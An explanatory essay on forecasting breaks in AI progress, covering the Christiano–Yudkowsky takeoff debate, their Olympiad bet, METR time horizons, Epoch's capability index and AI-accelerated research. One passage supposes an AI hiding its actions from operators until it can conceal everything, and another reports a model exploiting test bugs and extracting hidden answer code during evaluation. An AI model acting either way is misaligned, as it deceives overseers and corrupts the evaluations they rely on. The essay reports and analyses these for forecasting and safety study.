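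This is roughly how Christiano explains AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Individual programmers had set the earlier records, and then a large laboratory put a whole team on the problem. Even so, he thinks the jump equalled only a few years of progress. In a later transcript, *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

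The best-known counterexample is human intelligence. Our brains are not very different from chimpanzees' brains, yet only we build spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so it could easily have left a simple and very valuable change unmade. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so its sales will leap as soon as somebody notices. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should seldom miss such a large gain.

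### Thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that there is nearly always an earlier, slightly worse version, but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. Only about an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, but it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees may share 95% of our mental machinery, but they have not come close to reaching the Moon.

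He thinks, as he did in his 2007 post, that self-improving AI may have a threshold like the reactor's, where each improvement leads to an average of one more. A developer might see little difference between a system that averages 0.999 and one that averages 1.001 before running them.

But crossing a threshold does not by itself make a break abrupt. A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.001 per generation takes 693 generations to double. That would take nearly seven centuries if each generation of AI took a year to produce the next, but 29 days if it took an hour. Neutrons multiply so quickly that a reactor just above its threshold can double its output in minutes. The reactor comparison therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if AI systems can also improve one another quickly. Yudkowsky expects this because software can think much faster than people and can copy and examine itself.

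Alexander doubts the comparison for another reason. Discoveries aren't lost the way neutrons are when they escape or get absorbed, so any AI that reliably improves itself will get there eventually. He thinks the important question is whether each improvement takes longer than the last because the easy ones are gone, or less time because the AI is smarter. He also points out that AI can help with research long before it can do all of it. The human work needed for a breakthrough could shrink to a thousandth of an hour before it reached zero, and losing that last thousandth would make little difference. A sudden takeoff would therefore require a gap in which better AI brings almost no extra benefit until it brings an enormous one, and Alexander sees no particular evidence for such a gap.

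Yudkowsky's best evidence for a break is human evolution. He grants that evolution wasn't selecting for engineers, but he thinks it still showed that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can unlock a huge range of abilities, including many that were never selected for. If minds can work like that, AI developers may come across a similar change. Christiano explains why evolution might have gone so long without making the change, but he doesn't show that AI developers will find it in small steps.

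Behaviour can also change suddenly even if ability improves gradually. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first danger sign might therefore appear only after the AI had become good enough to act on its plans. A forecaster who measured what such systems did, rather than what they could do, would see no change before the catastrophe.

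### Overlooked ideas

Heavy investment smooths progress only if it goes to the right place. In the calculation above, fifty independent teams would almost certainly find the improvement within a year, but if they all share a blind spot, their chance of finding it is no better than a single team's.

Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for things that people could find out but few have. In Christiano's world, he says, nobody could spend a billion dollars on the key route to powerful AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. He thinks the history of technology is full of such cases. The Wright Flyer accounted for very little of transport spending, and the first nuclear reactor for very little of military research spending.

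Whether a field is crowded therefore depends on how broadly one defines it. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but very few people were trying to build anything like it. Anyone who uses Christiano's rule must decide beforehand which spending counts. Otherwise, they can explain any jump afterwards by saying it came from an area few people were working on.

In their November conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky applied the rule to a new program, EfficientZero. It learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that an earlier program, a version of DeepMind's MuZero, would have needed about four times as many frames. Yudkowsky thought the improvement might refute Christiano's view, because he considered the research central to the development of general AI.

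Christiano didn't find a fourfold improvement very surprising. By his rough guess, the best method had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after that. Few people were working on this problem, and it had almost no economic value. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had already put serious effort into it and failed. In that case, he might have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of making big progress.

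Yudkowsky replied that the final step to dangerous AI might also come from an area that few people had worked on. Christiano agreed that his forecast depended on this not happening. He expected the research that leads to transformative AI to be far more crowded than work on language models was in 2021. He said a major application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. Other people can investigate this factual disagreement by measuring how much money and effort went into each important advance before it happened.

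### What a smooth score leaves out

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky saw it as a leap, but Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the debate, pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on one well-known measure.

That measure was perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity measures a model's average uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

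Branwen replied that this had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. It could do many things that earlier models could not, and its score did not show at what point a model becomes useful. He argued that even people at OpenAI who believed in larger models could not have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters. He also thought it was important news that the trend had continued, since many researchers had expected it to stop.

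Alexander illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI whose perplexity starts at 100 and falls by one every year. At 80 it is useless, and at 79 it is strong enough to take over the world, so its progress in everything people care about is sudden even though its perplexity falls steadily.

A forecaster has to predict when the score will reach a given value and what a model with that score can do. Extrapolation helps only with the first. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who had watched AI develop on a few other planets would know where on the smooth curve each jump falls, and could use the curve to date the jumps. We lack that knowledge because we have only seen AI develop on Earth.

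Christiano thought the complaint was "totally bogus". He had never wanted to rely on perplexity alone, and was willing to predict how many jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it or how it would score on any benchmark in use. He expected gradual progress on these too. Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep many useful systems out of the economic figures. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but approval would still take as long.

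Branwen and Yudkowsky are right that a smooth score doesn't show when a new ability will appear, but it can still help estimate the odds. Suppose perplexity falls by one a year, as in Alexander's example, and a forecaster thinks a dangerous ability will appear at a perplexity between 80 and 60, with every point equally likely. The forecaster would then give each of those 20 years a 5% chance of being the one in which the ability appears.

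| Perplexity now, with no sign of the ability | 80 | 70 | 65 | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it appears in the next year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

She uses the trend to turn her uncertainty about the threshold into a hazard rate. If developers started to improve perplexity by two points a year, she would double the first three figures and expect the ability within a year in the last case. However, the range from 80 to 60 doesn't come from the trend. Researchers can estimate such a range for school mathematics by finetuning weaker models, but the range may be little better than a guess for an ability that nobody knows how to test.

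### New ideas and crossing curves

In the comments on the debate, one person divided progress into qualitatively new ideas and incremental improvements, and said that new ideas are much harder to predict. Turning a new idea into a product usually takes a lot of work, so the first version may be only slightly better than what people already have. A new idea therefore tends to produce a kink in the curve rather than a jump. But the trend before the idea is a poor guide to what happens after it, even if the curve is smooth at nearly every point.

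Christiano agreed with much of this but not with the description of the first version. He thought a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and takes time to catch up. In important fields, people notice it and invest in it well before then, so a forecaster can plot both technologies and estimate when the curves will cross. His examples were solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning, the use of large neural networks. He considered deep learning useless for almost all tasks in 2021 but expected it to overtake the alternatives fairly soon.

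Suppose an old technology has a performance of 100 and improves by 10% a year. A new one starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 100 | 121 | 146 | 177 | 214 | 259 |
| New technology | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Best available | 100 | 121 | 146 | 177 | 256 | 1,024 |

Someone who tracks only the bottom row sees steady growth of 10% a year until the new technology takes over, in the autumn of the eighth year, and growth of 100% a year after that. Nothing in the row gives any warning of this kink. But the second row makes it predictable. The time until the curves cross is

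years = log(old ÷ new) ÷ log(2 ÷ 1.1)

In year 2 this gives log(121 ÷ 4) ÷ log(2 ÷ 1.1), or 5.7 years, so a forecaster who knows both growth rates has nearly six years' notice. If she thinks the new technology grows by 80% a year rather than 100%, her estimate will be only about a year too late.

How much warning people get before a break depends on how good the first version of the new technology is and how fast people improve it. The next table shows how long the new technology takes to overtake the old one.

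| Performance of the first version | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it doubles every year | 7.7 years | 3.9 years | 1.2 years |
| If it improves tenfold every year | 2.1 years | 1 year | 4 months |

The commenter gave reasons to expect short notice for AI. Turning an idea into a working version takes less work in software, because computers and operating systems handle many of the details. An AI that could do great harm might take even less, since it would not need a convenient interface, regulatory approval or compatibility with other products. A forecast therefore depends on which stage of development the forecaster plots. A method may outperform its rivals in the laboratory years before it does so on the market, and it may already be dangerous at that earlier stage.

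Secrecy can turn the kink into a jump for outsiders. If the developers in the example publish nothing until year 10, outsiders see the record go from 236 in year 9 to 1,024 in year 10. By AI Impacts' method, this is a discontinuity of about 14 years, although the developers saw only regular doubling. Christiano accepted that private projects can produce such surprises, for instance by putting in twenty person-years of work before announcing anything, but he thought the surprises were getting smaller compared with the field as a whole.

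Even a visible curve is only useful if the forecaster knows that it will continue. Many new technologies double a few times from a low level and then stall far below the older technology. Someone who took every promising new technology seriously would get plenty of warning, but also many false alarms. Christiano's examples don't show how common false alarms would be, because nearly all of them are technologies that succeeded.

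The commenter also argued that even if a new technology always takes a few years to catch up, it may not exist yet, so progress can be quite predictable over the next year but not over the next decade. Christiano's reply does not refute this distinction.

On the other hand, new ideas don't always change the pace. Another commenter mentioned the chip designer Jim Keller, who describes Moore's law as a series of separate S-shaped curves. Each technique for shrinking transistors works for a while and then reaches its limit, and a new technique continues the trend. A forecaster could therefore have extrapolated Moore's law across many new ideas if she trusted that engineers would keep finding them.

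### Does anticipation remove breaks?

If people can see a jump coming, they have a reason to act early, which may turn the jump into a gradual rise. Similarly, if everyone knew that a share would rise from £100 to £120 tomorrow, they would buy it today and the price would rise at once.

This is another version of the argument that nobody can predict a discontinuity, based on incentives rather than the meaning of words. If investors smooth away every jump they foresee, the only jumps that still happen are the ones they didn't foresee. This is probably true of some jumps, but it depends on several conditions.

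Early investment has to produce something valuable. Suppose developers expect a £10 billion AI system to earn £100 billion a year. If a £5 billion version would earn £40 billion a year, it is worth building six months sooner because it would earn £20 billion in that time. But if the cheaper version falls below a threshold and earns nothing, nobody has a commercial reason to build it. Half a bridge carries no traffic, so having the plans for the George Washington Bridge years before it opened didn't make its span grow gradually.

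The people who foresee the jump must also be able to act on it. Yudkowsky argues that regulation often prevents this, and that only inventions good enough to get around the rules are worth developing. He also notes that no vaccine factories were ready when Covid-19 arrived, although the profits from fast vaccines in a pandemic were easy to foresee. Christiano thinks it unlikely that every country would block useful AI. But he grants that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and later started.

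Money can't always buy the discovery a technology depends on. Investors in 1935 who believed in Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction could have paid for more experiments, but not for uranium fission, which nobody had discovered yet. In such cases, anticipation makes the discovery happen sooner but doesn't make its effects gradual.

Investment can also jump. Christiano said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. A sudden change in investors' beliefs could cause such a jump. Anticipation would then have made the break come earlier, when people started to believe in it, and might have made it larger.

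Anticipation is best at preventing a jump when many people see it coming, anyone may enter the field, and the jump can be divided into profitable steps. It does little when only a few people foresee the jump, so a small group with good information may be able to predict a large discontinuity that the market doesn't prevent.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a prediction they disagreed on, so that they could later check who was right. They eventually found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. It has six problems, and a gold medal usually requires solving about five.

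Christiano first put the chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025 below 4%. He raised this to 8% after looking up old problems and finding that four solutions are sometimes enough. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms in early 2022. The AI had to exist before the contest and win gold in one of the four years from 2022 to 2025. They staked no money, only what Christiano called epistemic credit, measured in bits:

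Yudkowsky's credit if an AI wins gold = log₂(16% ÷ 8%) = 1 bit

Christiano's credit if none does = log₂(92% ÷ 84%) ≈ ⅛ bit

One bit means the result was twice as likely under one forecast as under the other. If there had been no gold medal, Christiano would have earned much less, because neither of them expected one and the result would barely have distinguished their forecasts.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Google also announced a gold-medal result. The deadline caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had originally spoken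 of the end of 2025. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the question by whether the AI had existed before the contest. The market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's agreement.

Yudkowsky won, but the result is only weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. Someone who had considered the two equally reliable should now put the odds at 2 to 1 in his favour. Someone who had given him only a 20% chance of being the better forecaster should raise it to 33%. It would take between four and five wins like this to move even odds to 20 to 1. Christiano would have needed more than thirty wins, because each would have provided only an eighth of a bit of evidence.

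Both men also thought a gold medal unlikely. A third forecaster who had said 50% would have scored about 1.6 bits better than Yudkowsky and 2.6 bits better than Christiano. That forecaster would have beaten Yudkowsky by more than Yudkowsky beat Christiano, so the result is not a triumph for Yudkowsky's way of predicting.

Christiano had warned that the bet would hardly test his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. Theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a gold medal would not show that trends are unreliable. Investment in the field had been low, so it would not show that crowded fields make sudden leaps either. Christiano nevertheless said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and people's choices than on a slow, smooth increase in scale. It would also raise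 his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about facts: whether general intelligence depends on a threshold, whether the decisive research will happen in a crowded field, and whether weaker systems will have time to change the economy. Evidence can bear on each of these questions, though some of it will come late.

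The rest of the disagreement is about how to forecast, and more evidence about AI might not resolve it. For example, the two sides differ about what to assume when there is no good evidence either way. Yudkowsky complains that *Takeoff Speeds* treats smooth progress as the default and then asks only whether the arguments against it are conclusive. He says one could write a mirror-image essay that treated a sudden takeoff as the default and found the arguments for a slow one inconclusive. Alexander replies by comparing the forecaster to a traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau. Even if there were three cliffs on the way, the traveller needs a good reason to believe that the largest cliff of all is a mile ahead.

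Alexander is right that someone who knows only the past trend should start from base rates, and Yudkowsky's objection doesn't change that. But someone who also has a model of what lies ahead should use it, and Yudkowsky thinks he has a rough one, drawn from human evolution and the theory of self-improvement. Whether that model is any good is again an empirical question.

They also disagree about what a view must predict to earn trust. Christiano thinks that anyone who says events have surprised others should be able to say in advance what will happen. He offered to bet on almost anything. He suggested that if Yudkowsky gave surprising events a 20% chance each and Christiano gave them 5%, they could collect five such events and see how many happened. If none did, Christiano's forecasts would score about 1.2 bits better than Yudkowsky's.

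Yudkowsky replied that his view is compatible with smooth progress in the near future. He also extrapolates straight lines for as long as they last, but where Christiano is confident that a trend will continue, he often thinks it might continue or break. That is a legitimate position, but a forecaster who holds it should attach a probability to the break. Otherwise, since he loses little credibility when the trend continues, he should get little credit when it stops.

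The disagreement is hard to settle mainly because both views predict nearly the same observations until very late. The clearest sign Christiano and Yudkowsky found was a year in which AI raised the growth of world output to 10%. Christiano thought this very likely to happen before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only when the world ended. Until then, the lack of such a year wouldn't by itself show that Yudkowsky is right, because powerful AI may be further away.

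## How have forecasts of AI progress dealt with breaks?

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky had no agreed measure of AI models' overall capability. Forecasters now have several, and their record in 2025 and 2026 shows how well they handled changes in the pace of progress.

### Testing a forecast from METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. If a model succeeds at half the tasks that take a person an hour, its horizon is one hour, even if the model finishes in minutes. METR measures length because AI agents seem to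 have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps, as it explains in its post of the same title (2025).

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. This gives a forecast that we can check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 273 days later, so the trend implied

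60 × 2^(273 ÷ 207) ≈ 150 minutes

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. At the old rate, going from 60 minutes to 320 would have taken 500 days, so the model was 227 days (about 0.6 years) early. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) later lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which changes this result little.

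| | Bottom of the interval | Estimate cut by 20% | Original estimate | Top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of Opus 4.5 (minutes) | 170 | 256 | 320 | 729 |
| Years ahead of the forecast | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

All of these figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. But because the metric doubles so fast, Opus 4.5 would have needed a horizon of about 510,000 hours, or roughly 250 years of full-time work, to meet that threshold. The lack of a ten-year discontinuity is therefore not very reassuring to anyone worried about sudden progress.

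The result looks more like a kink. Going from 60 minutes to 320 in 273 days means doubling every 113 days, and METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. Some of the difference comes from a change in the tasks. METR had just added 73 and removed 15, and for models since 2023 the doubling time was 165 days on the old set but 131 on the new one, although most of the models were the same.

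Kwa and colleagues had already raised the possibility that progress had sped up in 2024, but they had only six data points. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In mid-January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, she calculated that the long-run trend would bring it to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, with a one in five chance of more than about 40.

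That was a small allowance for a kink. Cotra was unsure whether one had happened, but her median was close to the 20 hours forecast without one. If there was a kink, and the horizon doubled every 109 days, the rate METR's old tasks gave for the period since 2024, it would reach about 62 hours. She could have published both forecasts with a probability for each. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at around 12 hours. More than half of the doublings Cotra had expected by the end of the year had come in about ten weeks.

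### How good is the measurement?

METR's estimates get less reliable as models improve. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been between about five months and two and a half years ahead of the old trend.

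Models also cheat on tests. In June, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs in its test more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

A reanalysis from November, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), examines errors in the human times. If METR's timings were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the number of doublings between them. For example, 60 and 320 minutes become 138 and 736, which are the same number of doublings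 apart. The worked test above could therefore still hold if the horizons were far off. It would not hold if the error grew with the length of the task, as it might if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. The reanalysis could not check for this.

In November METR published a new version with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

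### A kink that researchers found afterwards

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, about 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Two years at the faster rate put the best score 14 points above the old trend, or nearly two years ahead of it.

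Epoch AI found the break by fitting lines to past data, so it detected the break rather than predicted it. The date is also rough. Epoch AI dates the break in the index to April 2024 and a similar speed-up in METR's horizon to October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. If reasoning models caused the break in the index, April is too early. The method looks for a single date at which the slope changes, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

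A more thorough analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight curves. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the following months, then repeated this with later dates. On three of four metrics, the most accurate predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

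Nobody could have used that pair of lines before the break, because there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to. Adding the second line is like adding the extra term that Clements and Hendry describe, which is easy once you know that something has changed. People at OpenAI who tested the first reasoning model before its release had a much better chance of predicting that progress would speed up, though they probably couldn't have predicted by how much.

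The fourth metric, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for this metric, so a break would have been hard to see. The three metrics that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. A forecaster who expected reasoning models to improve everything equally would have expected too much.

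Extrapolation has worked well again since the break. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

### A leap on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a single test can jump even when the index rises in a straight line. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, while people could solve every environment. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. At 14 points a year, the index would have risen by about 7 points over those six months.

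The leap was less sudden than it looks from those two figures, because Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July. From March to July the record rose by about 7.4 points a month. At that rate the next 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months, but they took about 1.4, so Astra was three months ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' method. However, two earlier scores are weak evidence of a trend, and before March there was nothing to extrapolate.

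Even the shape of the rise depends on the scale. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of answering a typical question correctly is

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability))

If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 scores as chances of this sort, we can work out the ability behind each.

| | March | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
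| Ability implied by the formula | −5.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The two steps are about equal in percentage points, but the first is more than three times as large in ability. This calculation is only an illustration, since ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many moves a model makes, and neither scale is obviously the right one. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI has units we can trust for such comparisons. A small increase in a benchmark score may reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. The size of a point on Epoch AI's index depends on the assumptions of a statistical model, much as the size of an IQ point does.

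Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the model the puzzle and carries out its moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's neutral harness but 99.9% with a special one unavailable to rival developers. Changing the harness affected the score more than the six weeks of progress since Opus 5 did.

The index is smooth partly because it averages over many tests, so leaps on one offset slow periods on another. It is useful for forecasting how fast AI will improve in general, but poorly suited to forecasting when models will cope with unfamiliar environments, because it doesn't show at what score that ability appears. A forecaster would have to track the ability itself, and a test of it provides little information while every model scores close to zero.

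### When AI speeds up AI research

These forecasts all extend a trend or adjust one that has changed. Others predict a break caused by a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that once AI agents automate the research, progress that would take many years at the current rate would happen within months.

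Whether growth accelerates depends, as Scott Alexander noted, on whether smarter AI speeds up research by more than the loss of easy discoveries slows it down. Each time AI doubles in capability, we can compare the two:

ratio = (growth in the work needed per doubling) ÷ (growth in the speed of research)

Growth accelerates if the ratio is below 1, because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and fades if the ratio is above 1, because each takes longer. Suppose AI does all the research, doubling its capability doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

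| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second doubling | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third doubling | 6.8 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Fourth doubling | 5.1 months | 12 months | 40.5 months |

In the first column, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. Something, perhaps a shortage of chips or electricity, would stop the process before then, but the early doublings would not show at what point.

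AI does not yet do all the research. If people still do much of it, a doubling of AI capability might make research only 1.2 times as fast. Even the first column would then have a ratio of 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, and the feedback would fade. As AI takes over more of the work, the speed-up per doubling could rise gradually from 1.2 past 1.5, at which point growth would start to accelerate by itself. This threshold is like the one Fermi approached in Chicago, except that nobody has an instrument to measure the ratio. Developers also keep adding staff and computing power, which can hold progress steady or speed it up even while the ratio is above 1.

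In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough. In November, METR published the most detailed evidence so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express quotes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

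The estimate is fragile. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

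Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the ratio may still be above 1. A single doubling is a kink. The pace would have to keep rising without faster growth in staff or chips to show that the process is self-reinforcing.

Anthropic's employees reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, but it is also compatible with a modest overall effect. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, research as a whole goes about twice as fast:

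1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2

Making the AI infinitely fast at the same 55% would raise this only to 2.2, so further acceleration would have to come mostly from the part that people still do. METR saw no clear evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next year, but it changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and is not confident.

### Forecasts that include a break, and surveys that leave it open

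The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, put this feedback into a scenario called *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The scenario also relied on METR's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." But the scenario's line bends upwards, because each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40.

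In August 2025, the forecast that AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year seemed to be failing. METR had just found that GPT-5 could reach that success rate only on tasks of up to 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, called this strong evidence against the model behind the forecast and couldn't see how anything eight times better would appear that year. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the commenter was probably right about the deadline, but the forecast missed by only a few months. Part of the recovery may come from a change METR made to its tasks in between, which raised the length of task it estimated GPT-5 could complete half the time from 138 minutes to 214.

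Naam's objection is more serious because he questions whether the horizon means much outside benchmarks. Using data from inside the companies, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

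OpenAI's own estimates, in *Research acceleration* (2026), are a little more favourable to the trend. They show its agents' success rate rising from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as the trend Kwa and colleagues found. Task length can grow quickly at a 23% success rate and slowly at 80% if AI is learning to do harder tasks some of the time sooner than it is learning to do easy tasks reliably.

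METR's report on Anthropic led several people to move their forecasts earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the doubled pace several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI developing its own successors.) He was surprised that so many people were surprised. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was making their research faster, but people who doubted the companies could not make much use of those statements.

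In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes the updates that followed. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. Christiano, who defended smooth progress in 2021, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He always said a smooth takeoff could be fast, so this doesn't mean he has stopped expecting smooth progress.

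Forecasters can also ask a panel of experts for a date, but the answers can be hard to interpret. Suppose the median answer is 2050, assuming transformative AI arrives before 2100, and the median probability that it arrives before 2100 is 80%. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at only 40%, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050.

Members of such a panel may disagree about breaks even when they give the same date, such as 2050. One may expect steady progress to lead to transformative AI that year, while another gives a 50% chance of a sudden acceleration before then and expects a long wait otherwise. The panel's median therefore can't refute the mechanism that *AI 2027* proposes. Finding out what the panel thinks of that mechanism would require asking about it directly.

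### Which measurements would give a warning?

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests for a break in AI progress. One is whether simple scaling models still predict performance. Failures across many fields would point to a break, but only after it had begun. Another test, whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, is closer to the cause. A break could still begin before this test is met, because METR found that at Anthropic most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people.

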